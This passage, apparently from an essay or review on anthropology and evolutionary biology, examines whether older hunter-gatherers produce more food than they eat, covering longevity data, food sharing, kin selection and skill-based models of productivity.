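# Older foragers as food producers and holders of knowledge

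## Foragers, food sharing and the question about the old

Foragers are people who live mainly by hunting, gathering and fishing. They share food widely, within and between families, and old people eat some of what the camp brings in. Into their sixties, many foragers still bring in more food than they eat. Eventually, though, their strength fails and they need others to feed them. Do groups feed their old people in exchange for what they still contribute, in return for what they contributed earlier, or without any return?

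Each answer predicts something different. If the group supports old people for what they can still contribute, support should last only while a person's residual value stays above zero. Residual value is what a person can still contribute from now on, less his or her upkeep, which is the food, energy and other resources needed to keep that person alive and well. If the group is returning past help, support should depend on how generous the person was and continue after he or she stops being useful. If support is a gift, it need not depend on either past generosity or remaining usefulness. The same question would arise for people in general if AI systems came to outdo them at nearly every kind of work. People would then stand to AI systems somewhat as an old forager stands to a camp of strong adults, and it is far from obvious what they could still offer that would cover their upkeep.

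A net producer is someone who produces more food, in calories, than they eat over the same period, and the difference is their surplus. The length of the period matters because a hunter who kills one large animal a month eats more than he produces on most days but may still be a net producer over the month. A transfer is food, care or information that one person gives to another. It is downward if it goes from old to young and upward if it goes from young to old.

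### Five peoples

Most of the evidence comes from a few small populations. *Longevity among hunter-gatherers* (Gurven and Kaplan 2006), a conference draft of a study published the next year, describes how five of these populations lived when fieldworkers recorded their births and deaths.

The Hadza of Tanzania's eastern Rift Valley eat mostly wild foods and get perhaps 5 to 10 percent of their diet from farmers. The Ache of Paraguay moved through tropical forest as full-time foragers until the 1970s, when contact with outsiders brought epidemics; the survivors settled and took up some farming. The Hiwi live on the savannas of Venezuela, and in the late 1980s they got 68 percent of their calories from meat and most of the rest from roots, fruits and a tree legume. The !Kung, or Ju/'hoansi, foraged in the Kalahari desert of Botswana and Namibia. Most have since settled near Herero and Tswana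 herders, but many adults in the main study had spent most of their lives foraging. The Tsimane of lowland Bolivia are forager-horticulturalists who live in villages along rivers and get most of their food by fishing, hunting, gathering and tending small gardens.

### Sharing as insurance

Food sharing is usually explained as protection against bad luck in hunting. Suppose a hunter makes a kill on one day in four. If his family relies on his kills alone, it gets no fresh meat on 75 days in a hundred. If five such hunters pool their kills, and their luck is independent, all five fail on only about 24 days in a hundred (0.75 to the fifth power). The average family eats the same amount of meat, but it arrives more evenly, and a large animal feeds several households before it rots.

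Ache food sharing looks much like this. *Why Do Foragers Share* reports Kaplan and Hill's 1985 finding that hunters gave roughly 90 percent of game items to members of other families. Gatherers gave away about 60 percent of fruit, honey and palm fiber. Bliege Bird (2002) notes that foragers typically share large game and prized foods such as honey, but rarely share foods that come in small packages or that they can get reliably. This is roughly the pattern that insurance would produce. The same logic applies to longer misfortunes. *Sedentarization and maternal childcare networks* treats cooperation among mobile foragers as social insurance that also covers illness, accidents and disability. For example, a man with a broken leg receives food from others for two months and then contributes again when he recovers.

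But a pool of this kind only evens out luck, and an old person's shortfall is lasting. Suppose four adults each produce an average of 3,000 calories a day and eat 2,500, while an old man produces 500 and eats 2,000. On an average day he takes 1,500 more calories from the pool than he contributes, and he will never make up the difference. Insurance alone therefore gives the other four no reason to keep him.

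The four may partly be insuring themselves against their own old age, but that insurance depends on reputation or custom rather than on the exchange itself. A man of 30 who stops feeding a man of 75 loses no future meals from him. He loses something only if younger people remember what he did and treat him the same way forty years later.

The evidence suggests that insurance does not fully explain food sharing, even among people of working age. In *It's a Wonderful Life*, a study of the Ache, Gurven, Allen-Arave and colleagues (2000) start with the puzzle of why steady high producers give more than they receive, although they are the least likely to go hungry on a given day and so gain least from pooling. In a settlement in the Canadian Arctic, reciprocal sharing occurred mainly among highly productive hunters, according to *Sharing-based social capital associated with harvest production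 and wealth*, though that study had no data on the quantities exchanged. Mutual insurance seems to describe sharing among able producers fairly well, but it does not explain why some people keep giving more than they get back. Support for the old would be an extreme case of such giving.

### Kinship and Hamilton's rule

Much one-way giving goes to relatives, for which evolutionary biology has a standard explanation. *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation* describes the two ways cooperation can evolve. Helping may benefit the helper directly, as when the other person reciprocates, or indirectly, because the other person is kin and carries some of the same genes. Inclusive fitness counts both benefits. It is a person's genetic contribution to later generations through having children and helping relatives.

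The biologist W. D. Hamilton gave the condition for the indirect route in 1964. Natural selection favors a tendency to help when

*br* > *c*

where *b* is the benefit to the recipient and *c* the cost to the helper, both in expected surviving children, and *r* is their relatedness. Relatedness is the share of genes that two people have in common by recent descent: one half for parent and child or for full siblings, one quarter for grandparent and grandchild, one eighth for first cousins.

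Suppose a woman has food that would raise her own expected number of surviving children by 0.1 if she kept it, or her sister's by 0.3 if she gave it to her. For the gift to her sister, *br* is 0.3 × ½ = 0.15, which exceeds 0.1, so selection favors it. For a gift to a cousin with the same need, *br* is under 0.04, so selection works against it. Her father, who is 75 and will have no more children, is as closely related to her as her sister is. But if he only eats the food and lives a little longer, *b* is zero, and so is *br*.

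So close kinship does not by itself explain why anyone feeds a parent past childbearing. The benefit has to pass through the old person to someone younger. For instance, the meal might keep a father able to dig roots for his grandchildren or remember where to find water in a drought. Hamilton's rule therefore makes the question about continuing value more precise but does not answer it. The rule also concerns what selection favors over many generations, and people who feed a parent need not be calculating anything. A habit of affection that evolved because it usually brought a genetic benefit could easily persist in cases where it no longer does.

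### How long foragers live

All this would matter little if foragers rarely grew old, as many people have believed. In *Mortality, Senescence, and Life Span* (2017), Gurven and Gomes quote and reject Vallois's 1961 claim that among early humans "few individuals passed forty years". The belief draws support from foragers' life expectancy at birth, which is around 30 years.

That average is low mainly because so many children die. Gurven and Kaplan, in *Longevity Among Hunter-Gatherers* (2007), assembled death records for five forager peoples and found life expectancies at birth between 21 and 37. On average, 57 percent of children reached 15. Of those, 64 percent reached 45, and a person of 45 could expect to live about 21 more years. At these rates, 43 of every hundred newborns would die before 15, and the other 57 could expect to reach about 53. If those 43 lived two years on average, the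 average for all hundred would be about 31, though very few of them would die around that age.

Among people who reach adulthood, the most common age at death is about 72, ranging from 68 to 78 across the populations with good data.

| People | Life expectancy at birth | Share reaching 15 | Further years expected at 45 | Commonest age of adult death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadza | 34 | 57% | 24 | 76 |
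| Ache (before settlement) | 37 | 66% | 21 | 71 |
| Hiwi | 27 | 53% | 18 | 68 |
| !Kung | 36 | 59% | 20 | 74 |
| Tsimane | 42 | 73% | 21 | 78 |

The !Kung figure in the last column comes from 1963–74, when their way of life was already changing fast. The Tsimane figure may be a mistake, since Gurven and Kaplan print exactly the same set of numbers for the settled Ache, and *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*, a later overview of research on the Tsimane, gives 70. Adult deaths are also spread widely around the most common age. Only 2 or 3 percent occur at that age, and in these five peoples between 18 and 35 percent occur at that age or later. Most foragers who reached 15 died before 72. Still, a camp with nobody over 60 would have been unusual, and Gurven (2025), in *Long Lives Helped Early Humans Thrive*, reports people in their sixties, seventies and eighties in every forager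 group whose ages researchers have reliably established.

Ages in these groups are hard to establish because nobody had a birth certificate. Fieldworkers typically asked people to rank one another from oldest to youngest, then used a few individuals of known age to fit a curve that estimated the ages of the rest. The estimate for a particular old man could well be off by several years, but the errors could not be large enough to make a population of forty-year-olds appear to be seventy.

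Foragers are much more likely to reach old age than chimpanzees, which are among the closest living relatives of humans. Kaplan, Hill and colleagues, in *A Theory of Human Life History Evolution* (2000), estimated that 60 percent of foragers and 35 percent of wild chimpanzees survived to 15. At that age, foragers could expect to live another 39 years and chimpanzees another 15. Fewer than 10 percent of chimpanzees reached 40, while more than 15 percent of foragers reached 70. Later data have narrowed the gap somewhat. Gurven and Gomes, with records from two healthier sites in Uganda, estimate that a chimpanzee of 15 can expect to live another 20 years. At one of those sites, Ngogo, life expectancy at birth is almost 33, about the same as for foragers, though some deaths there probably went unrecorded. The gap in survival to later ages has narrowed less. Davison and Gurven (2021), in *Human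 uniqueness?*, estimate that 33 percent of foragers live to the end of the fertile years, compared with 10 percent of chimpanzees.

How much food older foragers need from others depends on when their ability to work declines. Among the peoples Gurven and Kaplan studied, the yearly risk of death is about 1 percent at age 10 and 2 percent at 40. It then doubles before 60 and doubles again by 70. Their anecdotal impression is that many people work vigorously through their sixties and few can do much in their seventies. Someone of 65 can expect to die between 70 and 76. If both points are right, a forager usually spends a few years eating without producing much at the end of a long working life, and the food eaten in those years is modest compared with what that person produced earlier.

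### Living foragers as evidence about the past

Theories of why humans live long concern the distant past, but they rely on evidence from people who lived in the twentieth century. Gurven and Kaplan state that modern foragers are not replicas of Stone Age ancestors. Each group has its own history of trade, disease and displacement, and together they occupy a small part of the range of environments that foragers once used. The groups also differ from one another. *Alcohol consumption, life history and extinction risk among Raute hunter–gatherers from Nepal* estimates life expectancy at birth among the Raute at 27.6 years for females and 21.1 for males, well below that of the Hadza or the Ache.

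Life tables reconstructed from prehistoric burials show only 2 to 9 percent of people reaching 50, but these figures are probably too low. Gurven and Gomes point out that by age 45 the tables imply death rates more than seven times those of living foragers, a bigger gap than the one between captive chimpanzees and living foragers. Prehistoric people cannot have differed that much genetically from people now. The method is more likely at fault, because old people's bones survive less well in the ground and an older adult's age is hard to determine from a skeleton.

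Another problem with the living populations is that they grow by about 1 percent a year on average. At that rate, a population would multiply roughly 20,000-fold in a thousand years, so past foragers cannot have grown this fast for long. Gurven and Gomes calculate that numbers would have held steady if women averaged only four births, or if only 41 percent of children survived to 15, but both figures are outside the range recorded for such peoples. Either death rates were higher than they are now, perhaps from more warfare, or fertility was lower, or long periods of growth ended in crashes. If death rates were higher or growth ended in crashes, fewer people may have reached old age in many periods than the table above implies.

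Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, raise a different objection, about how people lived rather than how long. Before anthropologists arrived, farmers and states had taken the richest river valleys and coasts, and had been trading with, taxing or displacing many foragers for centuries. The Hadza may have had iron for 500 years. The !Kung seem to have had stronger leaders and named groups with rights to land before herders moved in during the 1920s. Singh and Glowacki conclude that, from around 130,000 years ago if not earlier, some foragers lived in large settled communities with inherited rank, while others lived in the small mobile bands that textbooks describe. An old person who cannot walk far is easier to feed in a village with stored fish than in a camp that moves every few weeks, so the burden of supporting a frail elder could have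 differed greatly between communities.

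## How much food older foragers produce and eat

To find the age at which foragers stop feeding others and begin to depend on them, researchers plot how many calories an average person of each age in a population produces and eats per day. People have a surplus at ages where they produce more than they eat. Fieldworkers have measured production fairly directly for a few peoples. Consumption is mostly calculated, and the size of an older person's surplus depends a good deal on how researchers calculate it.

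### Weighing food and assigning meals

The Ache and Hiwi data come from anthropologists who lived with both groups and weighed their food. Kaplan and colleagues knew the age and sex of everyone who brought in food on each day they sampled. They subtracted the inedible part and multiplied the rest by its energy content. Where they had no measurements, they assumed that 85 percent of an animal's weight is edible and that a kilogram of mammal meat holds 1,500 calories (the kilocalories of food labels), a kilogram of fish 1,200 and a kilogram of fruit 700. Such assumptions can matter a lot. New field measurements found that only 35 percent of wild honeycomb and 6 percent of palm starch is edible by weight, which helped lower earlier estimates of how much the Ache ate.

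The researchers then calculate averages. For women in their fifties, for example, they add up all the calories the women brought in and divide by the number of person-days observed. A person-day is one person observed for one day. Days with no food count too, and they are common. *The importance of elders* (Davison and Gurven 2022) reports that 40 percent of Ache hunts, 65 percent of Hiwi hunts and 96 percent of Hadza big-game hunts fail. Someone who followed one Hadza hunter on thirty big-game hunts would have about a 30 percent chance of seeing no kill (0.96 to the thirtieth power), but a single giraffe would make the same man seem exceptionally productive.

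An estimate for a narrow group, such as men in their late sixties, needs more person-days of data than anyone has collected. The Ache diet sample included 3,645 person-days across all ages. If people over 50 made up a tenth of it, there would be only about 360 person-days for both sexes and all ages above 50.

Kaplan and colleagues estimated what each person ate by dividing the group's total production according to expected appetite, since nobody had weighed individual consumption. A young adult of either sex counts as one standard consumer, and a small child starts at 0.3. They used the group's survival rates to estimate how many people of each age it should contain, added up the standard consumers, and divided total production by that number.

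A hypothetical camp of six adults and five children brings in 20,000 calories a day. If each child counts as 0.4 of an adult on average, the camp has eight standard consumers and each adult gets 2,500 calories. An old woman who brings in 2,800 calories therefore has a surplus of 300. The calculation assumes that the camp eats exactly what it produces, so any surplus must be matched by deficits among other members. It also assumes that no food spoils and that old people eat the share it assigns them.

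### The Ache, the Hiwi and the Hadza

In 2000, Kaplan and colleagues could find food production by age and sex for only three modern foraging peoples, and they could not treat the data for all three the same way. For Hadza women and children, they had to estimate plant food. They took the amount gathered per hour in root and berry patches, which researchers had measured by timing people, and multiplied it by the hours spent foraging and by the share of those hours spent in the patch (60 percent for roots, 66 percent for berries). They gave the wet and dry seasons equal weight. Errors in the three terms compound, so if each is 10 percent too high, the estimate is 33 percent too high.

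Researchers weighed the large game that Hadza men brought to camp, which came to nearly five kilograms per man per day. The figures group all adult men together, so they don't show how much a man of 60 brought in compared with a man of 30.

In all three peoples, no child produced as much food as they ate before their middle or late teens, and adults made up the difference. By 15, children had eaten over 25 percent of the food they could expect to eat in their lifetime but had produced less than 5 percent of what they could expect to produce.

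More recent work suggests that the 5 percent figure is too low, at least for some peoples. Hagen (2026), in *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis With Help From Older Dependent Children*, points out that many studies counted only food that reached camp. When researchers followed Hadza children on their trips, the children often acquired more calories in a day than an adult needs. Kramer (2018), in *The cooperative economy of food*, reports that a boy among the Savanna Pumé, foragers on the plains of Venezuela, brings home about 3,200 calories of wild fruit and 700 of fish on an average trip, not counting what he eats along the way. Children who eat while foraging need less food at camp, so adults probably eat more of the camp's food than the standard method assigns to them, and their surplus is smaller than that method suggests. Adults also eat while foraging, though, so the size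 of the correction is unclear.

The sexes differed much more than one might expect from a general account of foragers as net producers.

| People | Calories per day, adult men | Calories per day, adult women | Men's share of adult calories | Women past childbearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ache | 5,590 | 1,055 | 84% | Less than half of men's output |
| Hiwi | 3,489 | 916 | 79% | Less than half of men's output |
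| Hadza | 8,089 | 4,397 | 65% | More than younger women, less than men |

Kaplan and colleagues also calculated total production minus consumption over adult life. From age 18 to death, Ache men produced about 21.6 million calories more than they ate, and Hiwi men 11.2 million more. Ache and Hiwi women ate more than they produced. Over the whole of life, Hadza men had a surplus of 16.7 million calories and Hadza women 3.4 million. The deficits printed for Ache and Hiwi women are too small to fit the daily figures. An Ache woman who produced 1,055 calories a day and ate the group average of about 2,700 would reach the printed lifetime deficit of 924,000 calories in about a year and a half. It is therefore safer to rely on the signs of these totals than on their sizes.

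Men brought in more calories than women in all but one or two of the ten foraging societies that Kaplan and colleagues compared. The best-known exception is the !Kung. When Richard Lee studied them in the 1960s, women appeared to provide more food than men. Kaplan and colleagues doubt that result. Lee's sample covered 28 days of a single month, and on two of those days he drove women to the nut groves. In a later study that covered all months of the year, men brought in twice as much meat in bush camps as at the settled waterhole. Results about small groups of old people must be even more sensitive to how and when the data were collected.

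### The high Hadza total

Kaplan and colleagues had doubts about their Hadza figures too, which implied that the average person ate about 3,400 calories a day, 26 percent more than among the Ache. (One of their tables gives 4,030.) Such a high intake is hard to reconcile with the Hadza's lower body weights. Hadza children of 10 weighed only 78 percent as much as Ache children of that age, and Hadza women weighed 89 percent as much as Ache women.

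Their suggested explanation is that the Hadza camps contained more children than the life table predicts. If the invented camp actually had ten children instead of five, it would have ten standard consumers, and each adult would get 2,000 calories instead of 2,500. The old woman would still bring in 2,800, so her surplus would grow from 300 to 800. If this explanation is right, Hadza adults ate less and gave away more than calculated.

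This is probably not the whole explanation, because later estimates of Hadza production are much lower. Using a newer compilation by Kraft and colleagues, Hagen estimates that one Hadza man and one Hadza woman together produce about 7,100 calories a day, or 3.1 times an average adult's daily energy use. The two figures in the table above add up to almost 12,500. Kramer cites returns of roughly 3,000 calories a day each for married Hadza men and women. Food eaten before it reached camp may explain some of the gap, but the older figures look far too high, especially for men.

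The correction matters for old age because the Hadza are the main example of a people whose older women produce a lot of food, but the example still seems to hold after it. Hagen estimates that a forager woman uses 2,019 calories a day on average, so a Hadza woman who brings in 3,000 still has nearly 1,000 to spare.

### Women and men past 50

Kaplan and colleagues plotted production past 50 on graphs but printed no calorie figures for people over 50 or over 60. They did write that Ache and Hiwi women past childbearing produced less than half as much as adult men, which would put these women under 2,800 calories a day among the Ache and under 1,750 among the Hiwi. The Hiwi limit is below the 2,019 calories that Hagen gives as an average woman's needs. The Ache limit is above it, but adult Ache women of all ages averaged 1,055 calories, and it would be surprising if the older ones produced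 nearly twice that, as they would need to do to reach 2,019.

Older Ache and Hiwi women were probably net consumers of food. Hadza women past childbearing produced more than younger women, largely by digging. Only 19 percent of their calories came from fruit, compared with 37 percent for women of childbearing age and 53 percent for teenage girls. By contrast, Kaplan and colleagues note that older !Kung women produced so little that the researchers who studied the Hadza asked, "Why don't elderly !Kung women work harder to feed their grandchildren?"

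Researchers have published even less about older men. Kaplan and colleagues write only that production, especially men's, rises until mid-adulthood and stays high until late in life. Davison and Gurven add that older men have much larger surpluses than older women among the Ache, Hiwi and Tsimane, while men and women have similar production curves among the !Kung.

Given these differences, Hooper, Gurven and Kaplan (2014) may be claiming too much when they write in *Sociality, Hierarchy, Health* that foragers remain net producers after they stop reproducing "in all observed cases". This may well be true when men and women are averaged together, as in their graph for the Tsimane, but it does not appear to be true of Hiwi women, and probably not of Ache women. On these figures, a Hiwi camp gave a woman of 60 more food than it got from her. If she made up the difference, she did so through work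 other than bringing in food.

Averaged over the three peoples, men supplied most of the surplus that fed children and women of childbearing age. *Reproduction and production in a social context* cites a stronger claim from an analysis of ten hunter-gatherer societies, in which men produced 68 percent of all calories and 97 percent of surplus calories. Women's share of the surplus can be this small even though they produce about a third of the food, if they eat about as much as they produce. For example, if a man produces 5,440 calories and a woman 2,560, and each eats 2,500, the woman has produced 32 percent of the food, but her 60 remaining calories are 2 percent of the surplus.

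The result also depends heavily on how much she eats. In 2000, Kaplan and colleagues assumed that young men and young women eat the same amount, but women are smaller. If the man in this example eats 2,581 calories and the woman 2,019, which are Hagen's averages, her surplus rises from 60 to 541 calories and her share of the couple's surplus from 2 to 16 percent, even though she produces no more food. A similar change in estimated consumption can turn anyone who produces about as much as they eat from a net consumer into a net producer, and many older foragers are probably in that position. Calories are also only one measure of food. In all three peoples, men supplied more than 93 percent of the protein that adults brought in.

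### Pooled production by age

Davison and Gurven give the most convenient figures for how much of a lifetime's production is still to come at a given age.

| | Remaining at 30 | Remaining at 40 | Remaining at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter-gatherers | 66% | 45% | 24% |
| Horticulturalists | 64% | 40% | 21% |
| Chimpanzees | 21% | 7% | 2% |

These percentages are shares of gross production, which includes everything that people eat themselves, so the 24 percent is not the share of a forager's giving that comes after 50. Chimpanzees past infancy find nearly all their own food and pass little on, so almost none of the 2 percent is surplus. The horticulturalists, who include the Tsimane, have larger adult surpluses than the hunter-gatherers, and their production declines more slowly. Yet a slightly smaller share of their production comes after 50, so the percentage is a poor guide to surplus.

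Davison and Gurven calculate that people over 50 make up 11 percent of a hunter-gatherer population. If they produce 24 percent of the food, each of them brings in about 2.2 times as much as the average person, including small children. An adult might eat 1.2 or 1.3 times as much as the average person. By this rough estimate, people over 50 as a group produce substantially more food than they eat.

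However, the curve behind this calculation covers only women, and it comes from the same data that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2000, so it does not independently confirm their findings. It also depends heavily on the Hadza. When the daily output of adult women is averaged across the Ache, Hiwi and Hadza, the Hadza contribute 69 percent of the total, and presumably even more among older women. The surplus of women over 50 in the pooled data may therefore come mostly from the Hadza figures that now look too high. Davison and Gurven did find similar patterns when they repeated their analysis for single populations. They also argue that leaving out men makes their estimate cautious, because men's surpluses are larger at most ages.

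Another of their measures, which depends less on any one age group, is the age gap between the people who produce food and the people who eat it. In the human populations they studied, the average calorie comes from someone about ten years older than the person who eats it, with a range from 5.6 to 13.6 years. For chimpanzees the gap is 2.6 years. On balance, then, food moves from older to younger people, though much of this could be 35-year-old parents feeding 8-year-old children.

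### Where the surplus ends

According to Davison and Gurven, food production falls steeply in people's sixties among hunter-gatherers and in their seventies among horticulturalists, whose garden work depends less on strength and agility. They describe the evidence for this as partly systematic and partly anecdotal.

Foragers' production can fall steeply with age and still exceed what they eat. A man who brings in 5,000 calories at 55 and eats 2,500 can lose half his output before he becomes a net consumer. A woman who brings in 2,400 and eats 2,000 reaches that point after losing a sixth of hers. If both decline at the same rate, he could remain a net producer for years longer than she does, although neither is fitter than the other. Appetite also falls, which delays the shift to net consumer a little. In the measurements that Hagen uses, energy use adjusted for body size stays level from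 20 to 60 and then declines.

A typical forager man probably stops being a net producer, someone who produces more food than he eats, in his sixties, and a horticulturalist man perhaps a decade later. For women, the pattern varies between peoples. Some Hadza women may remain net producers almost as long as they can dig, while many Ache and Hiwi women may never have been net producers. These differences are too large to give a single age for all foragers.

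Davison and Gurven call the data past age 70 sparse, and errors in estimated ages can place some people in the wrong decade. The sampling may also have left out the frailest people. The Ache production figures come from forest trips, most lasting 3 to 15 days, and Ache men walk about 15 kilometers a day. Anyone who could not keep up presumably stayed behind and was not sampled. In that case, the production curve would include only the fitter old people and overstate the average for their age.

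Another difficulty is that almost no one has followed the same foragers from youth to old age. Researchers instead compare people of 30 with people of 65 in the same year and treat the difference as the effect of aging, even though the two groups grew up in different circumstances. Hooper, Gurven and Kaplan point out that younger generations may be healthier, which would exaggerate the decline with age, but also less skilled at traditional work, which would understate it. The Ache provide direct evidence of the second problem. Kaplan and colleagues report that most young Ache men who grew up on reservations hunt much less successfully with traditional weapons than older men who grew up in the forest, so comparing the two groups would make hunting ability seem to hold up better with age than it does.

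### One woman's year

The example of a hypothetical woman of 68 shows how these quantities combine into a yearly food balance. On 170 days of the year she digs four kilograms of roots. Kaplan and colleagues assume that 88 percent of a common Hadza root is edible and that the edible part has 850 calories a kilogram, so she produces about 3,000 calories on each of those days. On another 40 days she picks two kilograms of berries, half of which is edible, and the edible part has 2,500 calories a kilogram. On the remaining 155 days she is ill, resting or busy in camp. She eats 1,900 calories every day, slightly less than Hagen's average for women because of her age.

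| Item | Calories over the year | Running balance |
|---|---|---|
| Roots | +510,000 | +510,000 |
| Berries | +100,000 | +610,000 |
| Food she eats | −693,500 | −83,500 |
| Preparing other people's food, 1 hour a day | +266,000 | +182,500 |
| Childcare that frees 100 hours | +73,000 | +255,500 |
| Baskets for others, 60 hours | +44,000 | +299,500 |

Counting only food, she eats about 230 calories a day more than she produces. Another 28 days of digging would have made up the difference, so a good year or a long illness could determine whether she is a net producer or a net consumer.

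The simplest way to convert the hours in the lower half of the table into calories is to estimate how much food someone else could have produced in that time. Davison and Gurven cite an average return of 729 calories per hour of foraging for hunter-gatherers. If the old woman spends an hour pounding and roasting food, and her daughter uses the hour this saves her to dig roots, the camp gains about 729 calories. At that rate, the old woman needs to free only 19 minutes a day for her daughter to dig to make up her whole deficit.

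Processing food and making and repairing things take up a lot of a forager's day. Kramer reports that people have to process about 70 percent of Hadza foods and 90 percent of Savanna Pumé foods before eating them. Hiwi women spend 2.3 hours a day processing food. Savanna Pumé women over 40 spend 2.6 hours, compared with 1.8 hours for those aged 13 to 40. Many women over 40 are not old, so it is uncertain whether women of 68 do as much. Savanna Pumé women also spend about 1.9 hours a day making and repairing things such as baskets, digging sticks, hammocks and shelters, and men spend about an hour. Kaplan and colleagues argue that older women have rarely been the main providers of food, but agree that they provide many important services, including childcare, toolmaking, food processing and camp maintenance.

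The figures in the lower half of the table are probably upper limits. The daughter might rest during the hour she saves, or the nearest roots might be too far away for an extra hour to help. Some of the cooking is also for the old woman herself. If the cook gets credit for a meal, the person who dug the roots should get less, because the standard accounts already credit the digger with every calorie in the finished food. Counting her cooking this way would shift credit among the camp's members without adding to what the camp eats.

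Childcare is the most doubtful entry in the table. It is worth 729 calories an hour only if the mother would otherwise have had to stay in camp. *Hunter–Gatherer children's close-proximity networks*, a study of the Agta of the Philippines and the BaYaka of central Africa, found that siblings and unrelated campmates were most involved with infants and toddlers. If a girl of 9 would have minded the baby anyway, the grandmother's help frees no one to forage, and the 73,000 calories in the table fall to zero. The grandmother may still look after the baby better than the girl would, but no one has estimated that benefit in calories.

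The same reasoning also increases the estimate of what old people take from others. The standard accounts count only food, although someone who can no longer walk far may also need others to fetch water and firewood or carry belongings when the camp moves. If a helper gives up an hour of foraging every day to do this, the group loses 266,000 calories a year. That is as much as the old woman in the example contributes by preparing food, and more than three times her shortfall in food.

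## How skill and strength shape productivity over a lifetime

A forager's food production rises for decades before it falls, and how long an old person stays useful depends partly on why it rises. Strength peaks early. In *Modeling Growth and Senescence in Physical Performance Among the Ache*, Walker and Hill tested Ache people over the age of 10 and found that performance tended to peak in the early 20s. If food production depended on strength alone, a hunter would be past his best at 30 and might have little to offer at 60, but if it depended mainly on learning, he could stay productive long after his strength began to fade.

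### Foods that take years to master

The main theory that emphasizes learning is embodied capital theory, which Kaplan and colleagues set out in 2000. Embodied capital is the strength, skill, knowledge and social ties that a person builds up and that raise later productivity. The idea comes from economics, where a student gives up wages now to earn more later. Young foragers likewise spend years eating more than they produce, then make up the difference over a long, productive adulthood.

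According to the theory, this pattern evolved because humans came to depend on foods that are rich in energy but hard to get. In the ten foraging societies that Kaplan and colleagues compared, people got about 60 percent of their calories from hunting and 32 percent from foods they had to dig up, crack open or pry loose, such as roots and nuts. Only 8 percent came from foods they could simply pick. Chimpanzees spend about 95 percent of their feeding time on such foods.

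Among the Ache and the Hiwi, people mostly reach their best returns later for foods that are harder to obtain, as expected if difficulty delays production.

| Food | People | Age at which returns peak or level off |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit | Ache | Mid to late teens |
| Palm hearts | Ache | About 20 |
| Honey and palm starch | Ache | Late 20s |
| Game | Ache | About 35 |
| Fruit | Hiwi | About 25 |
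| Honey (men) | Hiwi | About 25 |
| Game | Hiwi | 30 to 35 |
| Roots (women) | Hiwi | 35 to 45 |

The Ache figures measure food per day, which also depends on how long people choose to work, while the Hiwi figures measure food per hour. The Hiwi become productive at gathering fruit at a later age because many trips involve walking through the night to a distant grove and carrying a heavy load 10 or 20 kilometers home.

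Late peaks alone do not show that people are learning, since some of these tasks also need strength. The work on palms separates skill from strength a little better. Ache girls take longer than women to fell a palm and extract its starch, partly because they are weaker. But they also misjudge whether the tree will fall or catch in its neighbors, and they do not know how best to open the trunk. Kim Hill, one of the researchers, could chop down palms as fast as Ache women, so a lack of strength is very unlikely to explain why he could not extract the fiber as fast as they did, even with some practice.

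Hadza women are an exception, because they dig roots at the full adult rate by early adulthood. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that these women got plenty of practice as children and need only adult strength. That may be right, but it makes the theory harder to test, because both slow and fast improvement can then count as signs of learning.

### A model of childhood and lifespan

Kaplan and colleagues also built a mathematical model to check whether natural selection would produce long childhoods and long lives together. The model begins after infancy and divides life into a juvenile period, spent growing and learning, and an adult period, spent reproducing. Fitness, *W*, is the energy that an individual can expect to put into reproduction over a lifetime:

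*W* = *e*^(−*mt*) × (1 − *l*) × *P* / (*m* − *g*)

- *m* is the death rate, which is the same every year after infancy.
- *t* is the length of the juvenile period in years.
- *l* is the share of energy spent on survival, for example on fighting disease or watching for predators.
- *P* is yearly energy production at the start of adulthood.
- *g* is the rate at which production grows each year in adulthood through learning.
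- *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718.

The term *e*^(−*mt*) is the chance of surviving to adulthood, and (1 − *l*)*P* is the energy available for reproduction in the first adult year. Dividing by *m* − *g* adds up all the adult years, weighting each by the chance of living that long. Without adult learning, the sum is 1/*m*, the expected length of adult life, which is 50 years if *m* is 0.02. *m* must be larger than *g*, because otherwise expected lifetime production would be infinite.

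Selection can change both *t* and *l*. A longer juvenile period (*t*) raises adult production (*P*), but it also raises the chance of dying before reproducing. Another year of development is worthwhile as long as it raises *P* by a larger percentage than the yearly death rate, so the best *t* is the point where the two percentages are equal. Kaplan and colleagues put the lowest yearly death rate at about 1 percent for foragers and 3.5 percent for chimpanzees. At those rates, an extra year that raised adult production by 2 percent would be worthwhile for a forager but not for a chimpanzee.

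Spending more on survival lowers *m*, but it leaves less energy for growth in childhood and for reproduction in adulthood. At the best *l*, the gain from a little more spending equals the cost:

(−d*m*/d*l*) × (*t* + 1/(*m* − *g*)) = (−d*P*/d*l*)/*P* + 1/(1 − *l*)

The left side is the fall in the death rate multiplied by the number of years over which it helps, with adult years counting for more if production grows. The right side contains the proportional losses in adult production and in the share of energy left for reproduction.

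Learning increases the benefit of a lower death rate. Suppose the death rate falls from 0.025 to 0.020 a year, and ignore the effect on survival to adulthood. If adults learn nothing, so that *g* is 0, the term 1/(*m* − *g*) rises from 40 to 50, and the return from adult life rises by 25 percent. If production grows by 1 percent a year, so that *g* is 0.01, the term rises from about 67 to 100, a gain of 50 percent. The lower death rate would therefore be worth having without learning if it took less than a fifth of the energy that goes into reproduction each year, and with learning if it took up to a third. The gain is larger with learning because a lower death rate mostly adds years late in life, when learning has made adults most productive.

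More generally, selection lengthens childhood and increases the resources devoted to survival when the environment makes development more beneficial, when outside dangers such as predators and disease decline, or when adults continue to improve at a faster rate. Adult learning affects childhood only indirectly. It makes survival more valuable, so selection favors devoting more resources to it, and the resulting fall in the death rate makes it less risky to delay adulthood.

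The model shows that the theory is consistent, but its assumptions are unrealistic for old age. In the model, production keeps growing throughout life. With *g* at 0.01, someone 50 years into adulthood produces about 65 percent more than at the start. The death rate never rises with age, and there is no menopause, so adults of any age turn their spare energy into reproduction. The model can therefore explain why selection might lengthen a productive life, but it does not cover people who have stopped being productive.

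### Hunting skill at 40 sites

*The life history of human foraging* (Koster, McElreath and colleagues, 2020) provides the largest body of evidence on how long productivity lasts. It combines about 23,000 hunting records from more than 1,800 hunters at 40 sites, including some in Canada, Siberia, central Africa, the Amazon and New Guinea. None of these societies live entirely by foraging.

Nobody can observe skill directly, so the researchers inferred it from harvests. They assumed that a hunter's skill at age *x* is the product of a part that falls with age and a part that rises:

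skill = *e*^(−*dx*) × (1 − *e*^(−*kx*))^*b*

Here *k* is the rate at which a hunter gains ability, *d* is the rate at which he loses it, and *b* sets how much the rising part matters at a given site. The rising part includes both strength and knowledge, because the records rarely contain anything about the hunters except their ages.

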